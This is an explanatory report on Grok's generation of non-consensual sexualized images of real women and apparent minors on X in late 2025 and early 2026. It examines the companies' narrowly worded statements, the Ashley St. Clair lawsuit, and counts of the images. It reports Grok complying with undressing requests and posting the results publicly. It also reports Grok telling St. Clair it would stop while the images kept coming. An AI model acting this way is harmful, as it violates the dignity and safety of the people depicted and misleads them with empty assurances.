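# Musk's claim that Grok stopped making non-consensual sexual images of real people

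## Grok, its image tools and the images of December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is an AI chatbot from xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023. It answers questions, makes pictures and edits photographs, and it has its own account on X (formerly Twitter), which Musk also controls. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking the account to undress people, mostly women, in ordinary photographs. The account posted the results publicly, and within days X carried millions of sexualized images. In January 2026, Musk and his companies announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people. Whether the measures worked has been disputed ever since.

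### The companies

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In March 2025 xAI, which made the chatbot, took over X Corp., which runs the network, so one business then owned both. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. By July 2026 xAI was called SpaceXAI (Michigan Public, 2026), and in October it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. It was still called xAI when the images appeared, and the court papers use forms of that name.

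The merger of chatbot and platform matters in American law because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for what their users post. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, said in an interview for Nolan's *Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she's considering legal action* (2026) that courts had not yet decided whether the output of generative AI is third-party speech, which Section 230 covers, or the platform's own speech, which it doesn't cover.

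### Four places where Grok makes pictures

Grok has generated images since August 2024, and since March 2025 users have been able to upload a photograph and describe the changes they want. By the end of December 2025 they could do this in four places.

| Place | How a user makes a picture | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account on X | Tags the account in a post or reply and types an instruction | Anyone who can see the thread |
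| The "Edit image" button on X | Selects a picture that someone has posted and types a change | The user, and the public once the edit goes out as a reply |
| Grok in X, the chatbot tab | Types a prompt or uploads a photo in a private chat | The user, unless they share it |
| Standalone Grok, meaning Grok.com and the Grok app | The same, outside X | The user, unless they share it |

Musk advertised the button, the newest of the four, on 25 December with a video in which a user adds two children to a photo of a couple. When a user hovered over a picture, an icon appeared, a text box opened beneath it, and Grok returned the edit in seconds. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), X switched the feature on by default, offered no way to opt out and did not notify the person whose picture it was. PiunikaWeb (2025) described a long press that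 did the same on a phone, and a second button that turned any photo into a short video.

Grok Imagine, a name that recurs throughout the dispute, is xAI's generator of images and video. It has a "spicy" mode for adult content.

A restriction in one of these places may not apply in the others. After X tightened the rules for the @Grok account in January, the app and the website still let users generate sexual content in private, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

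### From a photograph to a public reply

A user found a photo of a woman on X and wrote a one-line request such as "hey @grok put her in a bikini". The image model used the photo and the instruction to generate a new picture, which kept her face and surroundings but invented the body under her clothes. The @Grok account then posted the picture in the thread, where the user could ask for something smaller or more transparent. Such requests did not always succeed. Reuters, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), found cases in which Grok stripped women to their underwear and went no further.

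Programs that undress people in photographs, often called nudifiers, had existed for years. Reuters noted that they had previously stayed mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels and had usually required some effort or payment. X removed the need for either and also gave the images an audience. Fedorczyk, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, pointed out that the same system can both make an image and immediately publish it to a potentially vast number of people.

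A public reply could appear under the woman's own post, where her followers and colleagues would see it. It also showed anyone who saw it that the request worked and how to word it. One altered picture that Grok posted in May 2025 had 121,700 views by 24 May, according to a fact-checking report that RoundCheck republished. Most of the requests that Reuters tallied on 2 January disappeared from X within 90 minutes, but others still had time to see and copy the results, and removal could not undo that.

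Outsiders can collect and count the @Grok account's posts because they are public, but a picture made in the chatbot tab or the standalone app leaves no public trace until someone shares it.

### Sexualized, nude, explicit, illegal

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or intimate pictures of a real person, authentic or generated, made or shared without that person's consent. Well before the Grok affair, the San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint* (2024) applied the term to the output of AI "undressing" websites, which make fake nudes of women and girls. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, and many laws ban it even when it is AI-generated.

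Much of the argument over Grok turns on four words that people use as if they meant the same thing.

"Sexualized" is the broadest term. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing (such as underwear or swimwear, including bikinis), or coated in fluid meant to look sexual.

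"Nude" is a narrower term, but its boundary is unclear. Gizmodo reported that in May 2025 Grok rejected prompts for complete nudity but produced images of people in lingerie and bikinis. By the winter, some requests specified see-through underwear, which NBC News, as quoted in The Nation (2026), regarded as practically the same as nudity. A filter that blocks only requests to remove all clothing would allow such prompts.

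"Sexually explicit" images show sexual acts or put the genitals on display. A nude image is not necessarily explicit in this sense, and most bikini edits are neither nude nor explicit.

Whether an image is illegal depends on the country, the age of the person in it and what each party did with it. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including ones made with AI, or to threaten to publish them. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process. Baldocchi explains in *Defective by Design?* that the act gives victims no civil damages. Separately from the law, xAI's acceptable use policy prohibits sexualizing children, and Bloomberg reported in *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) that pictures of minors in minimal clothing appeared to break that policy.

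None of the four words establishes whether the person in the image agreed to it. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, observed that a sizable part of the visible feed came from adult content creators who asked Grok to undress their own pictures to get attention. A count of sexualized images therefore overstates the amount of NCII, by a margin nobody has measured well. A company could also understate the problem by saying truthfully that its chatbot makes no nude images, or no illegal ones, while the chatbot still puts women in bikinis without their consent. In early January, Musk warned people who used Grok "to make illegal content", which left open how he regarded the other images.

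### May 2025 to 8 January 2026

The first complaints came from Kenya. In early May 2025, Citizen Digital's *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot* described users replying to women's photos and asking Grok to undress them. The technology site 404 Media reported on the requests on 6 May, after a tip from Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat. Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X*, found that the words "remove her clothes" were enough to get a picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie. After that report, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. By the end of the year, similar requests were working again.

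In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine with its "spicy" mode. That month the AI watchdog group The Midas Project and other organizations warned xAI in a letter that it was one small step away from a flood of non-consensual deepfakes. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's director, later told Reuters that they had described the generator as essentially "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

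Accounts differ on what set off the December surge. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, linked the complaints to the new edit button. The plaintiffs in a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI blame a December feature that let people tag @grok to alter someone else's picture, although Maiberg had described much the same thing in May. The detection company Copyleaks, cited by Baldocchi, traced the trend to adult creators who had Grok sexualize their own photos, after which other users tried the method on people who had not agreed. Conger and colleagues point to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from that date, Grok's image output on X rose about fourteenfold, to more than 4.4 million. These explanations are compatible. The tagging method was months old, the button drew wide attention to image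 editing, and Musk's post came just before the steepest rise, though the timing alone cannot show how much of it he caused.

Governments reacted within days. On 2 January French ministers reported the images to prosecutors as "manifestly illegal", and India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful content and report back. Musk posted laugh-cry emojis that day in response to bikini edits of famous people. xAI replied to reporters with "Legacy Media Lies". The @Grok account posted about "lapses in safeguards" and an urgent fix, which some news reports took for a company statement, but the account is a chatbot that generates text on request.

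Malaysia's communications regulator announced an investigation on 3 January. On 5 January Ofcom, the British regulator, said it had made urgent contact with X and xAI, and a European Commission spokesman called the output illegal and "appalling". The Paris prosecutor widened an existing investigation of X to include the deepfakes. Grok still complied with the request "put her in a transparent bikini" on 6 January, Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. X limited Grok's image creation on the platform to paying users on 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues, though other accounts give the date as 9 January.

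### Ashley St. Clair

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator with about a million followers on X, is the mother of one of Musk's children. In early January she found that users were having Grok undress her in photos from her profile. She replied in the thread that she did not consent. According to Business Standard (2026), Grok called the edit a joke and promised to leave her pictures alone unless she gave permission. She told Nolan that Grok acknowledged that she did not consent "and then it continued producing the images, and they only got more explicit". The promise was only generated text and did not block the next user's request.

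One picture showed St. Clair wearing nothing but a piece of floss, with her toddler's backpack in the background. She alleges that Grok made another by altering a photo of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini. A third put St. Clair, who is Jewish, in a bikini covered with swastikas. Fortune magazine, which published Nolan's interview, reviewed several of the images.

Her account of X's conduct is so far an allegation. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, she says X first told her that the images broke none of its policies, then promised not to allow her image to be used or altered without her consent. She says X later took away her premium subscription, her verification mark and her income from the account, while the images kept appearing.

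St. Clair's lawyers at C.A. Goldberg sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026, the day after X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing. Their central argument is that Grok is a defective product because its design was not reasonably safe. Baldocchi thinks this argument may offer a way around Section 230 because it targets the tool's design rather than what users posted. St. Clair also asked for an immediate order against further images of her. The judge refused but told xAI to explain why he should not grant one, as Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

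At the end of January, Ashley St. Clair said that the abuse "hasn't stopped" since the announcement and that people were still making the pictures on the standalone app and website (Nolan, 2026, *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex, is taking ...*).

Since then, the litigation has largely been about where the case should be heard. On the day St. Clair sued, xAI moved her case to federal court and filed its own suit against her in northern Texas, where its terms of service require users to bring their claims. She argues that the terms do not apply because she is suing over what Grok did with her likeness, not over her own use of the platform. *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the New York judge declined to pause the transfer of her case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene.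 He found that she had not shown her petition to that court was likely to succeed. In Texas, xAI has asked the court to let its own suit against her proceed, according to *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* (Law360).

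## What Musk, X and xAI said, and what each measure covered

Musk and his companies made many statements about the images during 2026. These statements cover different tools and different kinds of picture, and some describe a technical barrier while others only state a rule. For example, X's announcement of 14 January covered only what Grok did on X, so it did not conflict with St. Clair's statement at the end of January that people were still using the standalone Grok app and website to undress her in images.

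### The first days of January

The first statements came from the chatbot's own account, @Grok, which on 1 January wrote of "isolated cases" in which users had obtained pictures of "minors in minimal clothing", and added that "improvements are ongoing to block such requests entirely". The next day it acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a consumer-protection suit from March, presents these posts as admissions by the companies. That is doubtful, because the 1 January post, as reproduced in a footnote to the suit, ends with "(214 chars)", a character count that a press officer would probably have removed. A longer apology also circulated, for a picture of two girls whose ages Grok estimated at 12 to 16. According to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), Grok wrote it at a user's request,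 and xAI itself had published nothing.

X made its first official statement on 3 January through its X Safety account, saying that it acts against illegal content, including CSAM, by removing it and suspending accounts. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that X did not apologize for what Grok could do and blamed the people who typed the prompts. Musk also held users responsible, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Lawfare, which quotes Musk's warning, reports that X suspended some users.

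When a user tagged @Grok, xAI's model made the picture and the company's own account posted it. Musk compared this to uploading, but a person who uploads a picture already has it, and X only hosts it. Neither statement announced any change to Grok, and both concerned only illegal content, so they did not apply to a bikini edit that broke no law.

### The limit to paying users

From 8 or 9 January, the @Grok account sent a stock reply to free users who asked for an image. It told them that image generation and editing "are currently limited to paying subscribers", according to City of Baltimore, and linked to the subscription page.

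The message described a wider limit than X had imposed. It named no particular tool, so readers would have assumed that it covered all of Grok's image generation. In practice, the limit affected almost only people who tagged the Grok account. In mid-January, the chatbot tab in X, the website and the app still made images for free. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* credits The Verge with noticing this, and Gizmodo's reporter confirmed it in the tab with a free account. The "Edit image" button also remained open to free users on 15 January, according to The Washington Times (2026) and PBS News' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

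Subscribers could still ask for the same pictures as before. On 14 January, X repeated the limit and called it an "extra layer of protection" because people who abused the Grok account "can be held accountable". Presumably X can trace a subscriber more easily than an anonymous free user. That might deter some people, but it does nothing about pictures Grok has already posted at a subscriber's request.

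A Downing Street spokesperson objected that X had turned a feature for making unlawful images "into a premium service". Baltimore's lawyers argue that the limit made X's subscriptions more valuable just as the scandal was drawing people to the platform. The creation of sexual images slowed after the limit but did not stop, according to The Record's *Elon Musk's X says it will block Grok from making sexual images*.

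### Musk's posts of 14 January

By mid-January Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had opened a formal investigation of X. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. Musk, who had accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship", posted that day that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero" (Reuters, *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images*, 2026).

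Musk denied only that he knew of any naked images of children. The images of minors that people had complained about since New Year showed them "in minimal clothing". St. Clair says Grok used a photo of her at 14 to make a picture of her in a bikini. These images would not contradict his "literally zero", even if Musk had seen them.

Musk added that Grok makes pictures only when users ask for them and that "it will refuse" to make illegal ones (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He blamed unexpected results on "adversarial hacking of Grok" and promised that "we fix the bug immediately". In a separate post, he wrote that Grok was supposed to allow nudity only for imaginary adults, not real ones.

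These posts are the closest Musk himself came to giving an assurance, but what they rule out depends heavily on what is illegal. In a country where no law forbids making a bikini picture of a stranger, Grok could make one on request and Musk's statement would still be true. The remark about imaginary adults separates real people from invented ones, but it concerns nudity and describes what Grok was meant to do.

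The talk of hacking also fits badly with prompts such as "Put her in a transparent bikini", a plain request that Grok accepted on 6 January. NPR's Huo reported that Musk challenged users to break Grok's image moderation and that several quickly did.

### X's announcement of 14 January

X Safety published the main announcement that evening. According to DW and many other outlets, X said that new "technological measures" stopped "the Grok account" from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing", and gave bikinis as an example. The restriction applied to everyone, "including paid subscribers". X also announced a geoblock to stop users in some places from generating pictures of real people "in bikinis, underwear, and similar attire". According to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, X repeated the limit to paying users and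 said that it removes high-priority content, including CSAM and non-consensual nudity.

Almost every phrase in the announcement narrows it.

"The Grok account" means the public @Grok account, not the chatbot tab, the website or the app. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the "Edit image" button, which users operate without tagging anyone but whose results can be posted as public replies. Futurism (2026) quotes a slightly different version of the sentence, with "on X globally" after "the Grok account". That wording makes clear that the block applies in every country, but only on X.

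"Editing" means changing an existing picture, so it doesn't cover a request for a new picture of a named celebrity in underwear. The announcement mentions generating pictures from scratch only in the geoblock, not in the block on editing. This partly clears up a confusion for The Record, which could not tell which capability X was preventing and which it was merely geoblocking. Read literally, the announcement means that the @Grok account refuses everywhere to make such pictures by editing a photo of a real person, but refuses to generate them from scratch only in certain countries. In the chatbot tab, the geoblock is the only restriction. It is unclear whether xAI's engineers implemented the restrictions this way, and neither X nor xAI immediately answered Gizmodo's request for comment.

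"Real people" includes those who consent, so the @Grok account should also refuse an adult creator who asks it to show her in a bikini in her own photo. In this respect the block is stricter than a ban on NCII. It is probably also easier to build, since a program cannot tell from a photo whether the person consented. The program still has to distinguish real people from imaginary ones, because Musk wanted Grok to keep producing nude pictures of imaginary adults. This can be hard, since a generated face can look just like a photographed one.

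X's phrase "images of real people in revealing clothing" is ambiguous. It could mean photos in which someone already wears a bikini, though everyone took it to mean edits that put them in one. The larger problem is that the new block, as X worded it, covered only clothing. It did not extend to sexual poses that involve no change of clothes, or to the request, described by Baltimore's lawyers, to cover a child's face in "donut glaze" that resembles semen. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted both kinds of image as sexualized, and X's rules already forbade some of this material.

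"Where it's illegal" applies only to the geoblock. The phrase doesn't specify any country, so X decides which laws count. Few laws forbid pictures of people in swimwear as such. The relevant laws usually depend on whether the picture is intimate and whether the person consented, and some punish publishing a picture but not making it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States is one such law, so the geoblock may well not have applied to American users of the chatbot tab. TechSpot (2026) reported that it did apply in the United Kingdom, where, according to Gizmodo, lawmakers were still working to make such images illegal. If both reports are right, X applied the geoblock there before the new law was in place.

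A geoblock also depends on the user's location, and the woman in the photo may be somewhere else. Blocking British users does not stop someone in Texas from altering a picture of a woman in Leeds, and she and her friends could still see the result if that person posted it. Ofcom had said earlier that week that platforms could protect people in the UK without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the content. That describes a filter on what British users can view, while X described a filter on what they can make.

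The table sets the restrictions of January against the four places where Grok makes pictures.

| Restriction | @Grok account | "Edit image" button | Grok in X | Standalone Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users only, from 8 or 9 January | Yes | No, still free on 15 January | No | No |
| Block on editing real people into revealing clothing, 14 January | Yes, for all users | Not named | Not named | Not named |
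| Geoblock on generating real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire, 14 January | Yes, where illegal | Not named | Yes, where illegal | Not named |

The last column is the most relevant to whether Grok as a whole had changed. None of the measures X announced in January applied to the website or the app. On 15 January, Gizmodo used the website to generate a picture of Musk in a bikini, and the website would also remove the bikini. This did not break any of the promises made the evening before.

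### How the announcement grew in the retelling

Many readers learned of the announcement from a headline or a one-sentence summary, and several summaries were broader than the text. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that xAI was disabling people's ability to make such images with the chatbot, and its opening sentence didn't limit this to the @Grok account. An Agence France-Presse report, in The Jakarta Post's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), applied the geoblock to "all Grok and X users", which readers could easily take to include people using Grok's website and app. X had applied it to "all users", but only "via the Grok account and in Grok in X".

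Other reporters followed X's wording more closely. The Washington Times specified the X version of the chatbot and the editing of existing images. Huo told NPR's listeners that X would bar users from tagging Grok to make public images. She correctly identified where the restriction applied, but called the images "sexually explicit", while X had referred to revealing clothing. PBS News's headline included "in places where it's illegal", which is accurate for the geoblock but too narrow for the block on the account.

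Some of this is ordinary shortening, since X's post mixed two restrictions of different scope and separating them would have taken a long sentence. Still, X benefited from the broad version, because a reader of the Bloomberg headline would have thought the problem was solved.

### The claim that Grok had stopped

In early February, news outlets attributed the broad version of the claim to Musk. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that he "says his chatbot stopped making sexualized images without a person's consent". ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) referred to claims from Musk that Grok no longer produced such content without consent. Both articles report on the same test by The Verge, and neither quotes Musk saying this.

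Musk also did not say in any of his posts in the January coverage that Grok had stopped sexualizing people without their consent. He said that Grok would refuse illegal requests, that he knew of no naked images of minors, and that xAI would fix bugs, but he did not use consent as the test. The most likely explanation is that the outlets merged his posts with X's announcement and attributed the result to him. That is understandable, since Musk controls the companies and publicly defended Grok, but the unqualified claim is a paraphrase by journalists, and it would be unfair to treat it as a quotation.

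Because of this difference, each statement would take different evidence to disprove. A single sexualized picture of a real person, made with any version of Grok without that person's consent, would refute the claim as Engadget states it. Showing that the 14 January block failed requires an edit by the @Grok account that put a real person in revealing clothing. Musk's promise that Grok would refuse was broken only if the picture was illegal where Grok made it.

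A reporter for The Verge had Grok undress photos of himself in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website. Engadget compared the results with what X said about the Grok account, but the test did not cover that account. It does show that Grok went on undressing real people, though not that it did so without consent, since the reporter was editing his own pictures. For *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), Reuters told Grok that the subjects did not consent and still got some of the images.

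### April: a rule for users

In April NBC News reported again on sexual deepfakes made with Grok. X Safety replied that the company prohibits users from making "nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and from "using our tools to undress real people", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

In one way this was broader than anything X had announced in January. "Our tools" has no geographical limit and is not confined to the @Grok account, and "undress" covers more than bikinis. But in January X had described measures to prevent the editing, whereas in the words IBTimes UK quotes, it prohibited users from doing it. Evidence that Grok still undresses people counts against a claim that X prevents it, but not against a claim that X prohibits it, since users can break a rule that exists.

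xAI's acceptable use policy had banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" since January 2025. X's rules forbade sharing intimate photos of people "produced or distributed without their consent". Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, had told the US Senate in January 2024 that the policy extended to images that digitally put someone's face on another person's nude body. These rules were already in force when Grok posted large numbers of sexualized images on X at the end of 2025. They gave X grounds for suspending users, but they did not stop Grok from making the images.

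X's help page *US Take It Down Act* similarly forbids the "publication, sharing, or distribution" of intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and explains how a victim can ask for removal. A user who makes such an image in the app and keeps it on a phone has not published, shared or distributed it.

Baltimore's lawyers quote a stronger assurance, that Grok's spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people". Their footnote leads to a page that is on neither xAI's site nor Grok.com, so it is safer not to count those words among the company's statements. If xAI had written them, they would be its clearest technical promise, but they would be false.

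### November: protections "designed to refuse"

The company, by then called SpaceXSI, made its fullest statement on 23 November, the day Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits over the images. It said that protecting children was "non-negotiable" and that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It blamed people who had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Silverman quotes the statement at length.

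The company described the fix in one sentence, saying it promptly tightened the safeguards when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok Imagine "earlier this year". It said the safeguards are "designed to refuse any request" for explicit pictures of children or of real people, and that classifiers check every prompt before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards.

Here SpaceXSI went back to describing its technology, but left more room for failure than in January. A statement about what protections are designed to do can be true even if they sometimes fail. By adding that it keeps "testing and adjusting" the protections as abusers change tactics, the company more or less accepted that some requests get through. This position is more believable than a flat claim of prevention, but harder for outsiders to test. To disprove it, they would have to learn how SpaceXSI built the protections,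 or show failures so common and simple that no competent designer could have intended the result.

The statement is wider than the January block in one respect, because it concerns the Grok Imagine generator rather than a single account on X. It therefore seems to include the website and the app, although the company did not list them. It also refers to "any request" and mentions no countries.

The surge began in December 2025, and women in Kenya had complained about the same kind of request that May, so the company's statement is wrong to say the misuse started "earlier this year". "Circumvent" is also the wrong word for most of what happened in public posts on X, where users typed a short instruction in plain English and the @Grok account carried it out. The company may have meant people who hid their intent from Grok to get explicit pictures of children, and the word would be fairer for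 those cases.

In November SpaceXSI also referred to "explicit" images, whereas X had referred in January to "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Most of the edits that started the controversy were not explicit. A version of Grok that refused every explicit request but still edited a stranger's photo to show them in a bikini would fit the November description. Posting that edit from the @Grok account would break the promise X made on 14 January.

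## Counts of Grok's public images on X before and after the restrictions

The 14 January block covered the @Grok account, which is also the part of Grok whose output outsiders can count. Four sets of figures cover the weeks around New Year. Bouchaud (2026) published the earliest in *Grok Unleashed*, written for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that studies online platforms. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who tracks deepfakes, gave hers to Bloomberg, whose story The Star republished in full as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). On 22 January, Conger and colleagues published an estimate in The New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published another.

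| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | The account's posts in that time | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | Sexualized imagery of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
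| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, drawn at random | A photorealistic person in a sexual position or revealing clothing, or sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

### The first sample

Bouchaud collected the 20,000 images on 2 January without filtering them by content. About 8,500 users had requested them. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then classified each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether their clothing was minimal, and whether they were a public figure. People appeared in 94% of the images. Of the images with minimal clothing, 81% showed people who looked like women.

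Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions. A check that small is accurate only to within about ten percentage points, but it would have shown if the model was badly wrong. Bouchaud calls the full sample "not exhaustive" and makes no claims beyond it. It also leaves out any picture that X or a user had deleted before 2 January.

In the same report, 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is about 400 images, most of them not sexual, and it includes people who looked 18 and so may have been adults. Bouchaud looked through them and found 30, or 0.15% of the whole sample, that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Several came from one thread in which a teenager had posted a photo of herself and Grok complied when other users told it to put her in a "tiny black bikini" and in sexual poses.

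### Early January

Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour comes to about 160,000 images a day. The five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star. Its wording leaves it unclear whether that was for each site or for all five together, but Grok was far ahead either way. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. By the Times estimate, Grok posted that many sexualized pictures of women about every five hours, although a bikini edit is hardly equivalent to a pornographic video.

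Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, a much higher share than anyone else found. If that share held on the day of the count, the account was posting a total of about 7,900 images an hour. The Times total averages more than 20,000 an hour over nine days, including the day of Oh's count. The Star does not explain how Oh gathered the images. Oh's collection may have missed many posts, and a larger share of ordinary images than of sexualized ones. In that case, the figure of 6,700 sexualized images an hour is too low and 85% is too high.

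Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts from X, gave the Times a count of 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to decide whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by eye. They then applied the resulting share, 41%, to the whole period. Chance adds little error in a sample that large, but the estimate depends on how well the second model recognized sexual images. The Times meant the estimate to err on the low side.

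### Why 1.8 million and 3 million are compatible

The CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 images from those "publicly posted by Grok on X", as MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes them. It found 12,995 sexualized images in the sample. Scaling that up to all the images gives an estimate of 3,002,712, according to the CCDH table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

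Much of the difference from the Times figure arises because the Times counted only pictures of women, while the CCDH also counted men and children. If women made up 81% of the CCDH's sexualized images, as they did of Bouchaud's images of people in minimal attire, they would account for about 2.4 million of the 3 million. The CCDH also covered two extra days, 29 and 30 December, but these added only about 200,000 images of any kind.

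The gap of roughly half a million probably exists because one team's software judged pictures more strictly than the other's. The CCDH's definition, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, counts any photorealistic image of a person in swimwear as sexualized. The Times article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which classifies sexual and other harmful content and may well not flag an ordinary bikini photo.

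Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January. Readers who distrust the CCDH because of the lawsuit can use the Times figure, which is lower but still in the millions. X and xAI presumably know the exact number of images, since their systems made and posted them, but they did not respond to the Times.

### The 23,000 images of apparent children

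The CCDH's estimate for sexualized images of children is much less precise than its estimate for sexualized images in general, because it is based on far fewer pictures. The CCDH's table lists 101 images of this kind in a random sample of 20,000, or 0.5%. Each represents about 231 of the 4.6 million Grok images on X, which gives a total of about 23,000.

Another random sample of the same size would have turned up a slightly different number. For rare items like these, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, which here is 10. Statisticians usually allow about twice that, to get a range that would include the true value in 95 samples out of 100:

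101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 101 ± 20

The sampling error is therefore about 20% either way, so the estimate of 23,000 represents a range of 19,000 to 28,000. For all sexualized images, a similar calculation gives an error of only about 1%, or 30,000 images in 3 million.

This covers only chance variation in which images were sampled. Judging from a picture whether a person is a child could also introduce errors, and with so few cases even a low error rate matters. If software wrongly flagged one image in 500 across the sample, that would produce 40 false cases, a large part of the 101. A CCDH spokesperson said in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* that people had reviewed the sample manually, which should have removed most such errors. But if the reviewers looked only at pictures the software had already flagged, they would not have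 found any children it missed.

Bouchaud found 30 such images in a sample of the same size, a difference too large to be due to chance. The two studies covered different days, and Bouchaud's ended on 1 January, when the surge had barely begun. The CCDH also counted images with sexual poses or fluids, while Bouchaud's 30 were identified by clothing alone.

The CCDH checked its 101 images again on 15 January, the day after X's announcement, and found 29% of them still on X. One was a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had edited, at a user's request, to show her in a bikini. Engadget reported that even when a post was gone, the image still opened at its direct web address. By then X had said twice that it removes CSAM. Some of these images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, but a company looking for sexualized images of children on its own chatbot's account should have found more of them.

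### From about half to under a tenth

The best evidence for the company comes from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a report by AI Forensics, one of the company's critics. By 13 and 14 January, people in minimal attire appeared in fewer than 10% of the images that the @Grok account posted, down from about half two weeks earlier. The number of such images must have fallen even more steeply than the share, because the account was also posting far fewer images of any kind after 8 January. AI Forensics took the change as a sign that X had put some safeguards in place.

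The brief does not give a sample size for the second measurement or describe how AI Forensics collected the images. These omissions weaken the finding but do not invalidate it. Even a sample of 500 images would estimate a share of 10% to within about three percentage points, so the fall from one half is far too large to be sampling error. It would be a more serious problem if AI Forensics had collected the two samples differently. For instance, if it had waited longer after posting to collect one of them, X would have had more time to delete images from that sample.

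The share dropped before X announced the block on the evening of 14 January, or at the latest on the same day, so the announcement cannot have caused the fall. The block itself might have, since X wrote that it had already "implemented" its measures and may have switched them on some days earlier. Chan reported that Grok was still accepting bikini requests on 6 January, so if a filter caused the fall, it must have come into use in the week after that.

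The limit to paying users could also explain the change. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the account's images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had carried on as before, the number of images would have fallen by 78%, but the share showing people in minimal attire would have changed only if subscribers had already been requesting different images from other users. That is possible, because free users made enough of the earlier images to account for nearly all the bikini edits. AI Forensics does not give the separate shares for the two groups that would show whether this happened.

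One unsigned summary suggests that the limit was not enough. The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash* attributes to Oh a later count of about 1,500 harmful images an hour, or 60% of the account's public output. The number is plausible, because 22% of 6,700 is just under 1,500. It would mean that subscribers carried on as before and that something else brought the share down by 13 January. But the summary does not say where the figure comes from, so it is weak evidence.

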